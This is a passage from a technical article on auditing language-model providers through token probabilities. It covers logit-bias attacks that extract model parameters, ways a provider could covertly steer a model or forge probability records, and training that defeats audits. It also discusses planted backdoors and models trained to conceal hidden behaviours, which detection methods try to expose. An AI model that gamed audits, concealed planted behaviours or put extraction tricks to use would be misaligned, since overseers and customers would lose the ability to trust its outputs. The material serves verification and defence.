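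A logprob request may fail even where the API accepts it. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, all four older models that one developer tested returned the logprob of the emitted token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when the developer asked for two or more. Another developer got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error from GPT-5.4 mini. It is worth testing the exact model and request before planning an audit around them.

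Google offered the record and then withdrew it for newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, July 2025) announced that the Gemini API on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, would return log probabilities (logprobs) for the chosen token and up to 20 alternatives. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a later thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported getting logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply was that this was intended and that Gemini 3.x models no longer return logprobs, but it gave no reason.

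Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 11 services in March 2025 for *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Five returned logprobs for the top 5 or top 20 tokens, two returned a single token's logprob, and four, including Anthropic, returned none.

Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model and choose where to record the probabilities. Customers who rent the model from a hosting company get only what the host returns. Among hosts of open models in the March 2025 survey, Together.ai returned one logprob per position and AWS Bedrock returned none. But customers can run their own copy of the same model and compare its output with the host's.

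### What each level of access allows

An auditor who has only the emitted token's logprob can't see the alternatives but knows their total probability. If the emitted token's probability is above 0.95, no alternative can reach the 5% threshold, so the auditor can skip that position. For the remaining positions, the auditor needs other evidence, such as repeated sampling.

An auditor can start searching for contradicted alternatives with just a list of the few most probable tokens, but to continue those alternatives, the auditor also needs a provider that lets them set the beginning of an answer.

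A top-20 list is a poor substitute for teacher forcing, which scores a text that the auditor supplies. Scoring a ten-token sentence with top-20 lists would take ten requests, each supplying the tokens before the one being scored, and would work only if every token appeared in its list.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, needed scores of this kind. They studied whether text from untrusted sources influences an AI agent's choices. For example, a user asks the agent to send a contract to Alice, while a note from an unknown source names someone else. The agent may still write Alice's address, so the output looks fine. To measure the note's influence, the researchers scored the correct choice with and without it. For a choice *y* of *m* tokens after prompt *P*, where token *t* has probability *q*ₜ, the score is

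$$v_y(P) = \sum_{t=1}^{m}\left[\ln q_t - \ln(1-q_t)\right]$$

Adding a competing claim labelled as untrusted lowered this score by 1.10 on average, which divides the product of the tokens' odds by three, and adding one labelled as trusted lowered it by 2.08. Changing only the label changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases, so most of the influence would not have shown in the outputs. One part of the study scored every combination of eight pieces of context, or 256 prompts per task. These experiments all used open-weight models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the researchers had to use a forced choice between options instead, which worked as a substitute only for GPT-4o mini.

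### Why providers withhold probabilities

Probabilities can reveal part of the model. The last layer multiplies a list of hidden numbers by a fixed matrix to produce the logits. Someone who collects enough complete sets of logits can work out the length of that list and recover the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

Providers that returned only a few logprobs once seemed safe from this, but many of them also accepted a logit bias. Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, showed how to combine the two. The user adds a bias *b* to one token, large enough to lift it into the returned list. If its biased probability is *p*′, its original probability is

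$$p = \frac{e^{-b}\,p'}{1-p'+e^{-b}\,p'}$$

For example, a token with a probability of 0.0001 would not appear in a top-five list. A bias of 10 raises its probability to about 0.69, which puts it on the list, and the formula converts that figure back to 0.0001. Biasing five tokens at once recovers the probabilities for a whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens in 20,000 requests. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used logit bias to extract part of the models behind commercial services. Several major providers then removed or restricted the feature, according to Cai and colleagues.

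In 2024, OpenAI changed its API to report logprobs from before the logit bias is applied. A biased request now returns the same logprobs as an unbiased one, so Finlayson's formula no longer works. The reported logprobs are closer to the raw distribution, but an auditor can no longer look up a token that ranks too low to appear in the list.

The bias still affects which token the model emits, and those tokens also leak information about the logits. In exact arithmetic, biases can reveal only the differences between logits. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding can reveal their absolute values too. Computers store larger numbers with coarser spacing, and the spacing doubles at every power of two. When a biased logit crosses such a boundary, rounding can change which token is selected, in a way that depends on the logit's absolute size.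 Under the paper's assumptions about the arithmetic, at most 52 requests recover the exact values of two logits. Someone who also knows all the differences can then calculate every logit. In tests with a small Qwen model, this worked for all 128 inputs in each of three inference programs, including vLLM. Subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias can close the leak.

Besides protecting the matrix, a provider may withhold the probabilities to make its model harder to copy, because a competitor can train a copy more easily on lists of probabilities than on text alone. Cai and colleagues also list withholding information among the ways a dishonest provider could escape an audit. A customer can't tell from the missing field which reason applies.

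### Where a provider can alter the record

Suppose a provider wants the painkiller question answered "Yes", perhaps because a drug company pays for it. The unaltered model would give No 0.53 and Yes 0.32, and greedy decoding would pick No. The provider can change this in three places (the altered numbers are invented):

| Change | "No" in the record | "Yes" in the record | Emitted token |
|---|---|---|---|
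| None | 0.53 | 0.32 | No |
| Hidden instruction, before the capture point | 0.08 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Ban on "No", after the capture point | 0.53 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Ban on "No", with a false record | 0.08 | 0.90 | Yes |

A change before the capture point produces an accurate record of an altered system. If the provider adds an instruction that the auditor never sees, and the model then computes 0.90 for Yes, the record correctly shows 0.90. Steering the model, switching to a cheaper one, or adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies the model) has the same effect. The probabilities still sum correctly, the top token is the emitted one, and nothing in the record reveals the change.

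A change after the capture point leaves a mismatch between the recorded probabilities and the text. Under greedy decoding, a single position is enough to raise suspicion, such as when the text contains "Yes" but the record ranks "No" first by a wide margin. With sampling at temperature 1 and no truncation, the auditor has to count how often each token appears across repeated answers. If "No" has a recorded probability of 0.53 but doesn't appear in ten independent answers, the chance of this happening without a change is 0.47¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,900.

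A mistake can also cause such a mismatch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. The model put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and made obvious syntax errors in code. A raw record would probably have exposed the bug quickly, because emitted tokens would have ranked low more often than expected.

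In a false record, the provider reports numbers that were not used to choose the text. It may invent them or take them from a different model. More subtly, it may produce the text by any method, feed it to the advertised model by teacher forcing, and return the resulting probabilities, which are correct for that text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence shows that the model can reproduce the scores, but not that it generated the text. The auditor can still look for signs that something else generated it, such as a lower average token probability than the model's own text would have.

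### The Claude Fable case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that flag certain requests. When a request concerned a subject such as biology or cybersecurity, a less powerful model answered and the user saw a notice. The original system card (the safety document released with the model) said that for work on frontier language models, Anthropic would instead weaken the answers without telling the user, "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (quoted in Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*). Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually means training an adapter.

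All three methods take effect before the capture point, so even if users had been able to request raw logprobs, they would have received the weakened system's probabilities with no sign that anything had changed.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. The next day, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Anthropic's current *System Card* (2026) no longer contains the original description, but its changelog for June 11 records the replacement. Anthropic's apps now send flagged requests to the latest Claude Opus model and notify the user. The main developer API blocks such requests by default and returns a reason. Anthropic also confirms in the card that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities",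 and that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning.

Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor who sent requests resembling ordinary traffic would have needed about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and would then have had to notice that one answer was weaker than it should have been. An auditor who suspected which subject triggered the safeguard could have tested it directly, but would have needed something to compare the answers with. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 and fewer safeguards, so the few partners with access to it might have been able to make that comparison.

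Anthropic disclosed its policy, though deep in a 319-page document. Forethought is concerned about changes that a company doesn't disclose, which could apply to one political party's supporters or to a single person. It proposes that companies pledge not to use such changes, and that they publish "system specs" covering the model's training and everything else that shapes an answer. A pledge would also give employees a clear standard for reporting violations.

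### Re-scoring with reference weights

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can detect changes that can't be detected from the record alone. The auditor gives the copy the same prompt and answer and compares its probabilities with the provider's. In the hidden-instruction example, the gap between the logits of Yes and No is 2.42 in the provider's record and −0.50 in the trusted copy. Rounding can't explain a difference of 2.9, even in BF16. The false record in the table would fail the same comparison.

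If the provider returns only text, the auditor can still calculate how probable that text is under the reference model. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p* over the emitted tokens, which tends to be higher for text from a different model. However, a provider can easily defeat this test by adjusting the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights compressed to 4 bits, a common way to save money, and adjusted its temperature until the average cross-entropy matched the original's. The test then did little better than guessing at telling the two apart.

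The rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues compares whole distributions, not only averages. For each prompt, the auditor draws one answer from the provider and typically 100 from the reference model, then ranks the provider's answer among them by probability. If the provider's and reference model's answers come from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of low or high ranks is evidence of a difference.

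### Re-running with the same random seed

Cross-entropy and rank tests accept any text that the reference model could plausibly have written, so a provider could generate several answers, return the one it prefers, and still pass. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, makes this much harder because it also fixes the random numbers used in sampling.

Many inference programs, including vLLM, draw a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes this equivalent to drawing from the softmax probabilities. A seed, the starting value of the random number generator, determines all the random numbers. An auditor with the same model, prompt, settings and seed can therefore work out which token the provider should have emitted.

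In the painkiller example at temperature 1, the logits for No, Yes, Maybe and Other are 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0. If the seed produces the random numbers 0.3, 1.2, −0.4 and 0.1, the totals are 2.3, 2.7, 0.1 and −0.9, so the honest token is Yes. The score for a position is the gap between the highest total and the total of the token that the provider actually returned:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

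Here ℓ is a logit, *g* is the random number for that token, *T* is the temperature, *t̂* is the token the auditor expects, and *t** is the token the provider returned. The score is 0 if the provider returned Yes, 0.4 if it returned No, and 2.6 if it returned Maybe. Rounding sometimes produces a small positive score when two totals are close. Large scores, or too many small ones, indicate that the provider ran something else.

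The researchers tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens per configuration. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting compression of only the model's stored memory of earlier tokens took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because most of the output was identical to the honest output.

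Differences in hardware weakened the method for the largest model. When the researchers treated several types of chip as acceptable, the honest scores varied more, and the simple average could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Matching the auditor's hardware to the provider's made this test reliable again.

This check catches changes before and after the capture point, because it covers the whole path from the prompt to the token. The auditor needs the weights, the seed, the settings and any hidden instructions. Greedy decoding removes the need for the seed, so customers can already test hosts of open models this way. They have reason to do so, because some hosts of the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61% to 72% similarity with a reference version in how they used tools, according to a comparison cited by Karvonen and colleagues.

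For a closed model, the provider would have to supply the proof. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computation ran correctly without revealing the weights, but they are far too slow. At the speed of one system that Karvonen and colleagues discuss, proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. Cai and colleagues favour trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify what ran inside them. These are much faster but work only if the provider adopts them. For a token audit, the certified code would have to include the capture point and everything that modifies the prompt.

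### Comparing answers without probabilities

When a provider returns only text, an auditor can collect many answers from it and many from a trusted copy, then test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing does this with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

The function *k* measures how similar two answers are, for instance by counting the positions where they have the same token. The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is the average similarity between the sets. If the two distributions are the same, the result is zero. For one-token answers, the result is the sum of the squared differences in probability. If Maybe and Other each have a probability of 0.01 in the hidden-instruction example, the sum is 0.45² + 0.58² + 0.11² +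 0.02², or about 0.55.

To check whether a measured value is larger than chance would produce, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the value each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the measured one, the auditor reports a difference.

A provider can weaken the test by altering only some of the answers. If it alters a share *s* of them at random, every difference in probability is multiplied by *s*, and the squared measure by *s*². At 20%, the 0.55 in the example falls to 0.022. Cai and colleagues found the same weakness when they mixed answers from compressed and original versions of Llama models with 70 billion parameters. With a fifth of the answers from the compressed version, the test was positive about 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate. For smaller models, it usually failed to detect the compression even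 when every answer came from the compressed version. A change affecting 0.03% of ordinary traffic, as in the Fable case, would have no measurable effect.

Cai and colleagues found that the measure can be large between two services that run the same model, because their software differs. A positive result therefore doesn't prove that a provider substituted a cheaper model.

Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style did worse. They can tell model families apart with about 98% accuracy, but when Cai and colleagues used them to distinguish compressed versions from originals, accuracy was between 49% and 52%. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. Models usually named their family or developer but not their size or compression, and a hidden instruction could make them give another name.

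Any customer can also measure the length of an answer. A provider that charges per token earns more from longer answers, so it has a reason to inflate them. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes an audit for this inflation in which the auditor sends 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a harmless request for step-by-step reasoning, and measures how much the length of the answers changes. The researchers used 160 other questions to set the cut-off for the relative change at 0.60, and kept it fixed for the evaluation. This kind of audit measures the amount of text, so it can raise suspicion of a hidden instruction but can't show whether the provider changed the model's probabilities for any particular claim.

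### Tracking one token over time

An auditor without reference weights can use the provider's earlier behaviour as the reference. Chauvin and colleagues test whether the averaged logprobs for a single token of output have changed since the last check. Their method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, and it costs about a thousandth as much as earlier audits.

Auditing with logprobs takes fewer requests because each request reveals more. Suppose the probability of "No" falls from 0.53 to 0.51. An auditor who sees only sampled answers needs about 2,500 of them to get a standard error of 0.01, half the size of the change. The same change lowers the logprob by 0.038. If repeated readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average of 16 readings has a standard error of 0.005, so the change is easy to detect.

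This method can show that something changed, but not what changed or whether the provider was serving the model it claimed to serve when tracking began. A provider that had already substituted a cheaper model would appear stable. The method also needs logprobs, so it can't be used on GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 3.x models.

### The signature of the last layer

The matrix that providers want to protect can also identify a model. For example, a tiny model might have only two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, and a last layer that gives No the logit *a*, Yes the logit *b*, Maybe *a* + *b*, and Other *a* − *b*. For any prompt, the logits of Maybe and Other then add up to twice the logit of No. The same relation holds for logprobs, because softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit. A record with logprobs of −0.85 for Maybe, −1.85 for Other and −1.35 for No satisfies the relation. If the logprob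 for No were −1.00 instead, the record couldn't be a raw record from this layer.

The probabilities from a real model with 8,192 hidden numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 satisfy more than 90,000 independent relations of this kind. Invented probabilities, or probabilities from a model with a different last layer, would almost certainly break them. Cai and colleagues call this check embedding subspace analysis and include it among the methods for verifying a model.

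This test doesn't detect hidden prompts or steering within the model, because they change *a* and *b*, while the signature depends only on the matrix. It also doesn't detect an adapter unless the adapter modifies the last layer. The signature can therefore expose some false records and substituted models, but none of the methods Anthropic named for Fable would necessarily change it. The test also requires nearly complete records. A list of 20 logprobs is not enough, because some combination of 8,192 hidden numbers will fit almost any 20 values. Outsiders can no longer use Finlayson's formula to obtain the rest from OpenAI, because it now reports logprobs from before the logit bias.

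### Measuring calibration through logit bias

An auditor can measure some properties of a model's probabilities without seeing them. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, measure calibration using only the emitted token and a logit bias.

They ask questions with two possible answers and use greedy decoding. To find out whether the probability of Yes is at least *t*, they add this bias to its logit:

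$$b_t = -\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The model then emits Yes exactly when the original probability of Yes is at least *t*. In the painkiller example with only Yes and No allowed, Yes has a logit of 1.5 and No has 2.0, so the probability of Yes is 0.38. To test a threshold of 0.3, the bias is 0.85, which raises Yes to 2.35, and the model emits Yes. For a threshold of 0.4, the bias is 0.41, which raises Yes to only 1.91, and the model emits No. These two requests show that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.4.

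More requests per question would narrow the range, but calibration is measured over many answers, so the auditor asks each question only once. The auditor divides the questions into groups and gives each group one threshold. Suppose 100 questions get a threshold of 0.6. The model emits Yes for 50 of them, and Yes is correct for 36 of those. Another 100 get a threshold of 0.8, and the model emits Yes for 30, of which 27 are correct. Subtracting the second group's counts from the first's shows that about 20 in every 100 questions have a Yes probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and that Yes is correct for about 9 of those 20. That is 45%, whereas a calibrated model would be correct about 70% of the time, so the model is overconfident in this range. Repeating the subtraction for every range gives the gaps that make up the calibration error.

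The subtraction adds noise because the two groups contain different questions. Plaud and colleagues show that the squared error shrinks at least as fast as *N*^(−2/5) for *N* questions, compared with *N*^(−2/3) when the auditor can see the probabilities. At these rates, an auditor who can't see them needs about 316 times as many questions to cut the squared error to a tenth, rather than about 32 times as many.

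The method was tested on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with the probabilities hidden to imitate a closed service. With one request per question, it was much more accurate than asking the models to state their confidence. Recovering each probability by repeated biasing took four or five requests per question to reach the same accuracy. The same answers can also be used to choose a temperature that corrects overconfidence, which gave over 98% of the improvement possible with full access.

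The method works only if the provider accepts a logit bias, the model answers immediately with one of two tokens, and the auditor can request greedy decoding. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to omit the temperature setting whenever a model reasons, so GPT-6 Astra doesn't meet these requirements. The result describes the system as the provider runs it, including any hidden instructions, so it can show that the served answers are overconfident but not whether the model or the provider caused this.

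### Changes that only some requests trigger

A provider can pass most of these tests by behaving honestly when it recognises one. Cai and colleagues describe how a service could compare incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, send any match to the genuine model, and return that model's logprobs. All other users would get the cheaper model. A single-letter prompt sent every hour is especially easy to recognise. A provider can also pass without intending to deceive anyone. A safeguard like Fable's responds to the subject of the request, so a test on other subjects never triggers it.

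Re-scoring and re-running avoid this problem because the auditor can apply them to real users' conversations, choosing which ones to check after the provider has already answered. Checking a long answer also takes less computing time than producing it, since the reference model can process all the tokens in parallel. For a closed model, the developer would have to give an outside auditor secure access to the weights, along with the seeds and every hidden instruction for the conversations the auditor picked.

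## How training can remove the signal

Two models can write exactly the same text and have very different raw probabilities. The simplest case is a model whose logits are all a constant multiple of another model's. Under greedy decoding, with no penalties or biases, the two models pick the same token at every position, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which logit is highest. But softmax depends on the gaps between logits, and the gaps grow by the same factor. In the painkiller example:

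| Factor | No | Yes | Maybe | Entropy (bits) | Log-odds of No over Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 1.51 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.035 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.55 | 2.0 |

With a threshold of 0.2, an auditor would flag Yes at factors 1 and 2 but not at factor 4. At a factor of about 6, the probability of Yes also drops below 5%.

A temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as a factor of 2, but a factor built into the model by training changes the raw record, while temperature doesn't because it is applied after the raw capture point. Sampling at a temperature equal to the factor cancels it, so at factor 4 and temperature 4 the model would again answer Yes 32% of the time. An auditor can also undo the factor by calculation, as with a known temperature, but only if they know what it is. Otherwise, they can't tell this model from one that has good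 reason to be confident.

The change doesn't affect the ranking of individual tokens, because a higher logit always means a higher probability. *SCOPE-RL* (2025), a paper on controlling entropy during training, uses this fact in its proofs. Yes is second in every row of the table. But rank alone can't distinguish a runner-up with a probability of 0.32 from one with 0.0003, so an audit by rank would flag something at every position. The ranking can also change when an answer's probability is split among several tokens, because scaling lowers the answer's total probability relative to that of a single token. In the cathedral example, the tokens for the right answer together had 1.6 times the probability of "Mos", but at a factor of 2 they would have only 0.92 times as much.

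Real training doesn't scale all logits evenly. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models matched people's behaviour less well than their base versions in almost every comparison. It argues that sharpening alone can't explain this, since sharpening would leave the top answer unchanged. The scaling example is still a useful warning, because it shows how much information the recorded probabilities can lose without any change in the text.

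### How reinforcement learning narrows the distribution

Nobody has to intend this. Suppose a developer trains the model on the painkiller question, with a reward of 1 for No and 0 for anything else. In the most basic form of reinforcement learning, the average step changes the logit of token *i* by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where *r*ᵢ is the token's reward, *r̄* is the average reward under the current probabilities, and η is the step size. With a step size of 1, which is unrealistically large, the first step lowers Yes from 0.32 to 0.25 and the second lowers it to 0.19. The greedy answer was No before the training and is still No afterwards.

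If No is correct, the developer wants this result. But the formula contains only the reward, so it would shrink Yes just as fast if raters had preferred No for its tone. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour answers that are already likely under a base model, even among equally correct answers.

*ENVS* (2026), summarising 2025 work by Cui and colleagues, reports that entropy fell throughout training under four common algorithms. Entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely also tend to earn above-average rewards. Each step then samples from a distribution that the previous step narrowed, which reinforces the narrowing. Rewarding an unlikely answer raises entropy, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out. If the reward in the example went to Yes, one step would raise the probability of Yes to 0.41 and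 lower that of No to 0.45. Entropy would rise slightly at first, then start to fall once Yes became more likely than No.

The penalty that developers add for moving away from the original model might seem to protect the alternatives. It is usually the reverse KL divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i^{\text{new}} \ln\frac{p_i^{\text{new}}}{p_i^{\text{old}}}$$

The divergence weights each term by the token's new probability, so a token whose probability falls to zero contributes nothing. Deleting Yes and renormalising the rest gives a divergence of only 0.39. With the two distributions swapped, it would be infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the divergence in both directions during training. A stronger penalty sharply reduced the usual divergence, but the swapped divergence fell much more slowly because the model had dropped some of its original ways of reasoning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level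 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. For rewards that only distinguish right from wrong, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a weak penalty leads to collapse onto a few answers.

### How much narrowing researchers have measured

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base and post-trained Llama models by their branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would have the same average entropy. Post-training cut it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. For scale, two tokens with probabilities of 0.955 and 0.045 have a branching factor of 1.2, and an audit with a 5% threshold would miss the less likely one. (Yang and colleagues measured after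 a top-p setting of 0.9, so the raw figures would be somewhat higher.)

The loss is greatest where many factual answers are decided, but part of it may come from the opening words. When the researchers gave a base model a short opening in the style of a post-trained one, its branching factor also dropped quickly. This suggests that the base model already contained these low-branching continuations and that post-training steers towards them.

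Reinforcement learning has produced similar declines in entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. *VIMPO* (2026) reports that entropy fell almost continuously under both versions of GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question.

The most worrying measurements for an auditor come from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Jin, Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems. Entropy fell on maths prompts and, less sharply, on prompts from other fields. The average token probability rose for both correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between the two narrowed, so a high probability became weaker evidence that an answer was right. This agrees with the sharpening of wrong answers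 in the commitment-failure study.

The decline in entropy can be avoided. GRPO limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, and when Jin and colleagues increased that limit from 0.20 to 0.28, entropy rose instead of falling. In another run they held entropy near its starting level, and the model did better on a maths competition than one trained without this control. *UloRL* (2025) attributes much of the decline to repeated training on tokens that already have a probability above 0.99. Excluding those tokens from training made entropy rise in all three models tested.

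Entropy can also rise when training goes wrong. In the unstable runs that *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) examines, it rose sharply just as the rewards collapsed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on example answers can increase or decrease a model's diversity. An auditor who finds fewer strong alternatives in a new version of a model therefore can't assume that it is more accurate, or even that narrowing is the cause, and has to check accuracy separately.

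### Rewarding a clean audit

The problem gets worse if a developer uses the audit's results to train the model. In the earlier example, a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 on each of 100 questions, and is wrong on 40 of them. An audit with a threshold of 0.2 flags all 100. Multiplying the logits by 4 changes the probabilities to 0.84 and 0.16, so the audit flags nothing, even though the same 40 answers are still wrong.

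A training process that penalises flags would reward this change as much as learning the 40 missing facts, and the facts are probably harder to learn. Choosing among finished models by their audit scores creates the same bias on a smaller scale. A developer choosing between the original and the sharpened model this way would pick the sharpened one and gain no accuracy.

I know of no experiment that used a contradiction audit as the reward, but several have rewarded closely related numbers.

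*Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) studies models rewarded for the probability of their own tokens or for low entropy. Their reasoning became shorter for a time, and then the models collapsed. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) examines rewards for agreeing with the majority of a model's own answers, which a model can easily earn by giving the same answer every time. It proposes excluding the answer's tokens from the update so that the reward acts only on the reasoning.

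Low entropy and good performance can also go together, which makes the incentive harder to notice. *No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to their training runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here *R* is performance, *H* is entropy, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Performance reaches its maximum, *b* − *a*, when entropy is zero and no alternatives remain. A developer who saw accuracy and audit scores improve together might credit the audit, when in fact training had removed the model's alternatives. Accuracy can improve without losing those alternatives, as it did in the run where Jin and colleagues held entropy steady.

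Researchers have also trained models to evade other kinds of monitors. For example, *AuditBench* (2026) trained its test models to resist disclosing their hidden behaviours.

### Comparing with a reference model

The main remedy is to compare the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, ideally the version from before the training. In the painkiller example, the reference model's logit for No is 0.5 above Yes and 1.5 above Maybe. If the gaps in the new model are 2.0 and 6.0, both have grown fourfold, which suggests general sharpening. If they are 2.0 and 1.5, only Yes has moved relative to the other answers, and the auditor should find out why.

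*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a whole vocabulary. The method runs both models on ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 passages. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and it counts how often each token appears in these lists. One test model had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward systems prefer and was then trained to conceal them. The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. Spanish text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers that had not shown up with English text.

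The tokens reveal a subject, but the auditor still has to work out what the model does with it. General sharpening could also fill the list with tokens that were already likely, so it seems sensible to estimate and remove a common factor first.

An auditor can also exaggerate the difference and let the model write. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) samples from these logits:

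$$z^{\text{amplified}} = z^{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{after}} - z^{\text{before}})$$

If training raised a harmful token's logit from −5 to −2, setting α to 1 raises the logit by another 3, to 1. That makes the token about 20 times as probable relative to any token whose logit didn't change. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, fine-tuned a small Llama model on data in which 5% of the medical advice was bad. On an unrelated question, 1 in 10,000 of the model's answers was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 when α was set to 0.3.

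The method also worked on a model with a hidden trigger. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the planted phrase appeared in 1 answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. So at least some trigger-trained models show signs of the planted behavior in their normal probabilities, although Goodfire notes that a perfectly trained one would never produce the phrase without its trigger. The amplified rates don't measure how often users would see these answers. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on the method, so at least one developer has tried it on a released model.

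### Distill to Detect

Some biases are hard to find because they affect the text only when a user raises a particular subject. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted two such biases, preferences for owls and for the soft drink Fanta, in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. For the owl bias, they instructed a copy of the model to name the owl as its favourite animal, then trained the original to match the copy's token probabilities on continuations of number sequences. The training text never mentioned owls. They chose a version of the model that often named owls when asked about animals but mentioned them no more than usual on other subjects.

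To expose the bias, they trained a small add-on, called a cartridge, for the unmodified base model, using 5,000 everyday requests unrelated to animals or drinks. The cartridge works like an invisible opening to the prompt, about 16 tokens long. Training adjusts it until the base model's probabilities resemble the suspect model's. The cartridge is too small to copy every difference, so it captures the strongest consistent one and loses the many small adjustments that keep the bias out of unrelated answers. The base model with its cartridge then shows the preference more clearly than the suspect model did.

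An AI auditing agent questioned each model in 30 separate sessions. These are the shares of sessions in which it named the right preference:

| Planted bias | Suspect model | With cartridge | With LoRA adapter | With full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl, Llama | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Fanta, Llama | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Owl, Qwen | 12% | 40% | 7% | 23% |
| Fanta, Qwen | 8% | 47% | 7% | 3% |

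The LoRA adapter, a larger set of added weights, and the full copy also learned the preferences, but they were large enough to learn the concealment as well. Cartridge size mattered for the same reason, and 16 tokens gave the best results in a range from 4 to 64. The owl preference survived further training on maths. The agent still found it in 28 of 30 sessions after reinforcement learning had raised the model's maths score from 68.5% to 78.5%.

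These results probably overstate how well the method works. Talaei and colleagues planted the biases with a prompt, and a cartridge is well suited to reproducing the effect of a prompt. They expect the method to work less well on hidden triggers, poisoned training data and direct edits to the weights, where the change may not be concentrated in one strong pattern. They also told the agent that the model had a planted preference. In about a quarter of sessions, the agent reported a bias towards nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. The paper reports no sessions with a clean model, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

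The method needs the base model and, in these experiments, the 50 most probable tokens at each position. No commercial service in the surveys above returns that many.

### Finding what an answer leaves out

A search for contradictions can't catch a model that misleads by omission, like the one that described a counterfeit without saying who made it. The December 2025 blog post *A new test for if your LLM is subtly manipulating you* tries to catch such models with contrastive decoding, which generates text by comparing two models.

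The author imagined a company that wants its model never to mention PyTorch, a popular tool for machine learning, and trained Qwen3-8B to answer programming questions with a rival tool, JAX. On 50 new questions, the model never used PyTorch. The test then had a second model, Mistral 7B, write answers that it found likely and the suspect found unlikely. In simplified form, the score for a continuation *y* is

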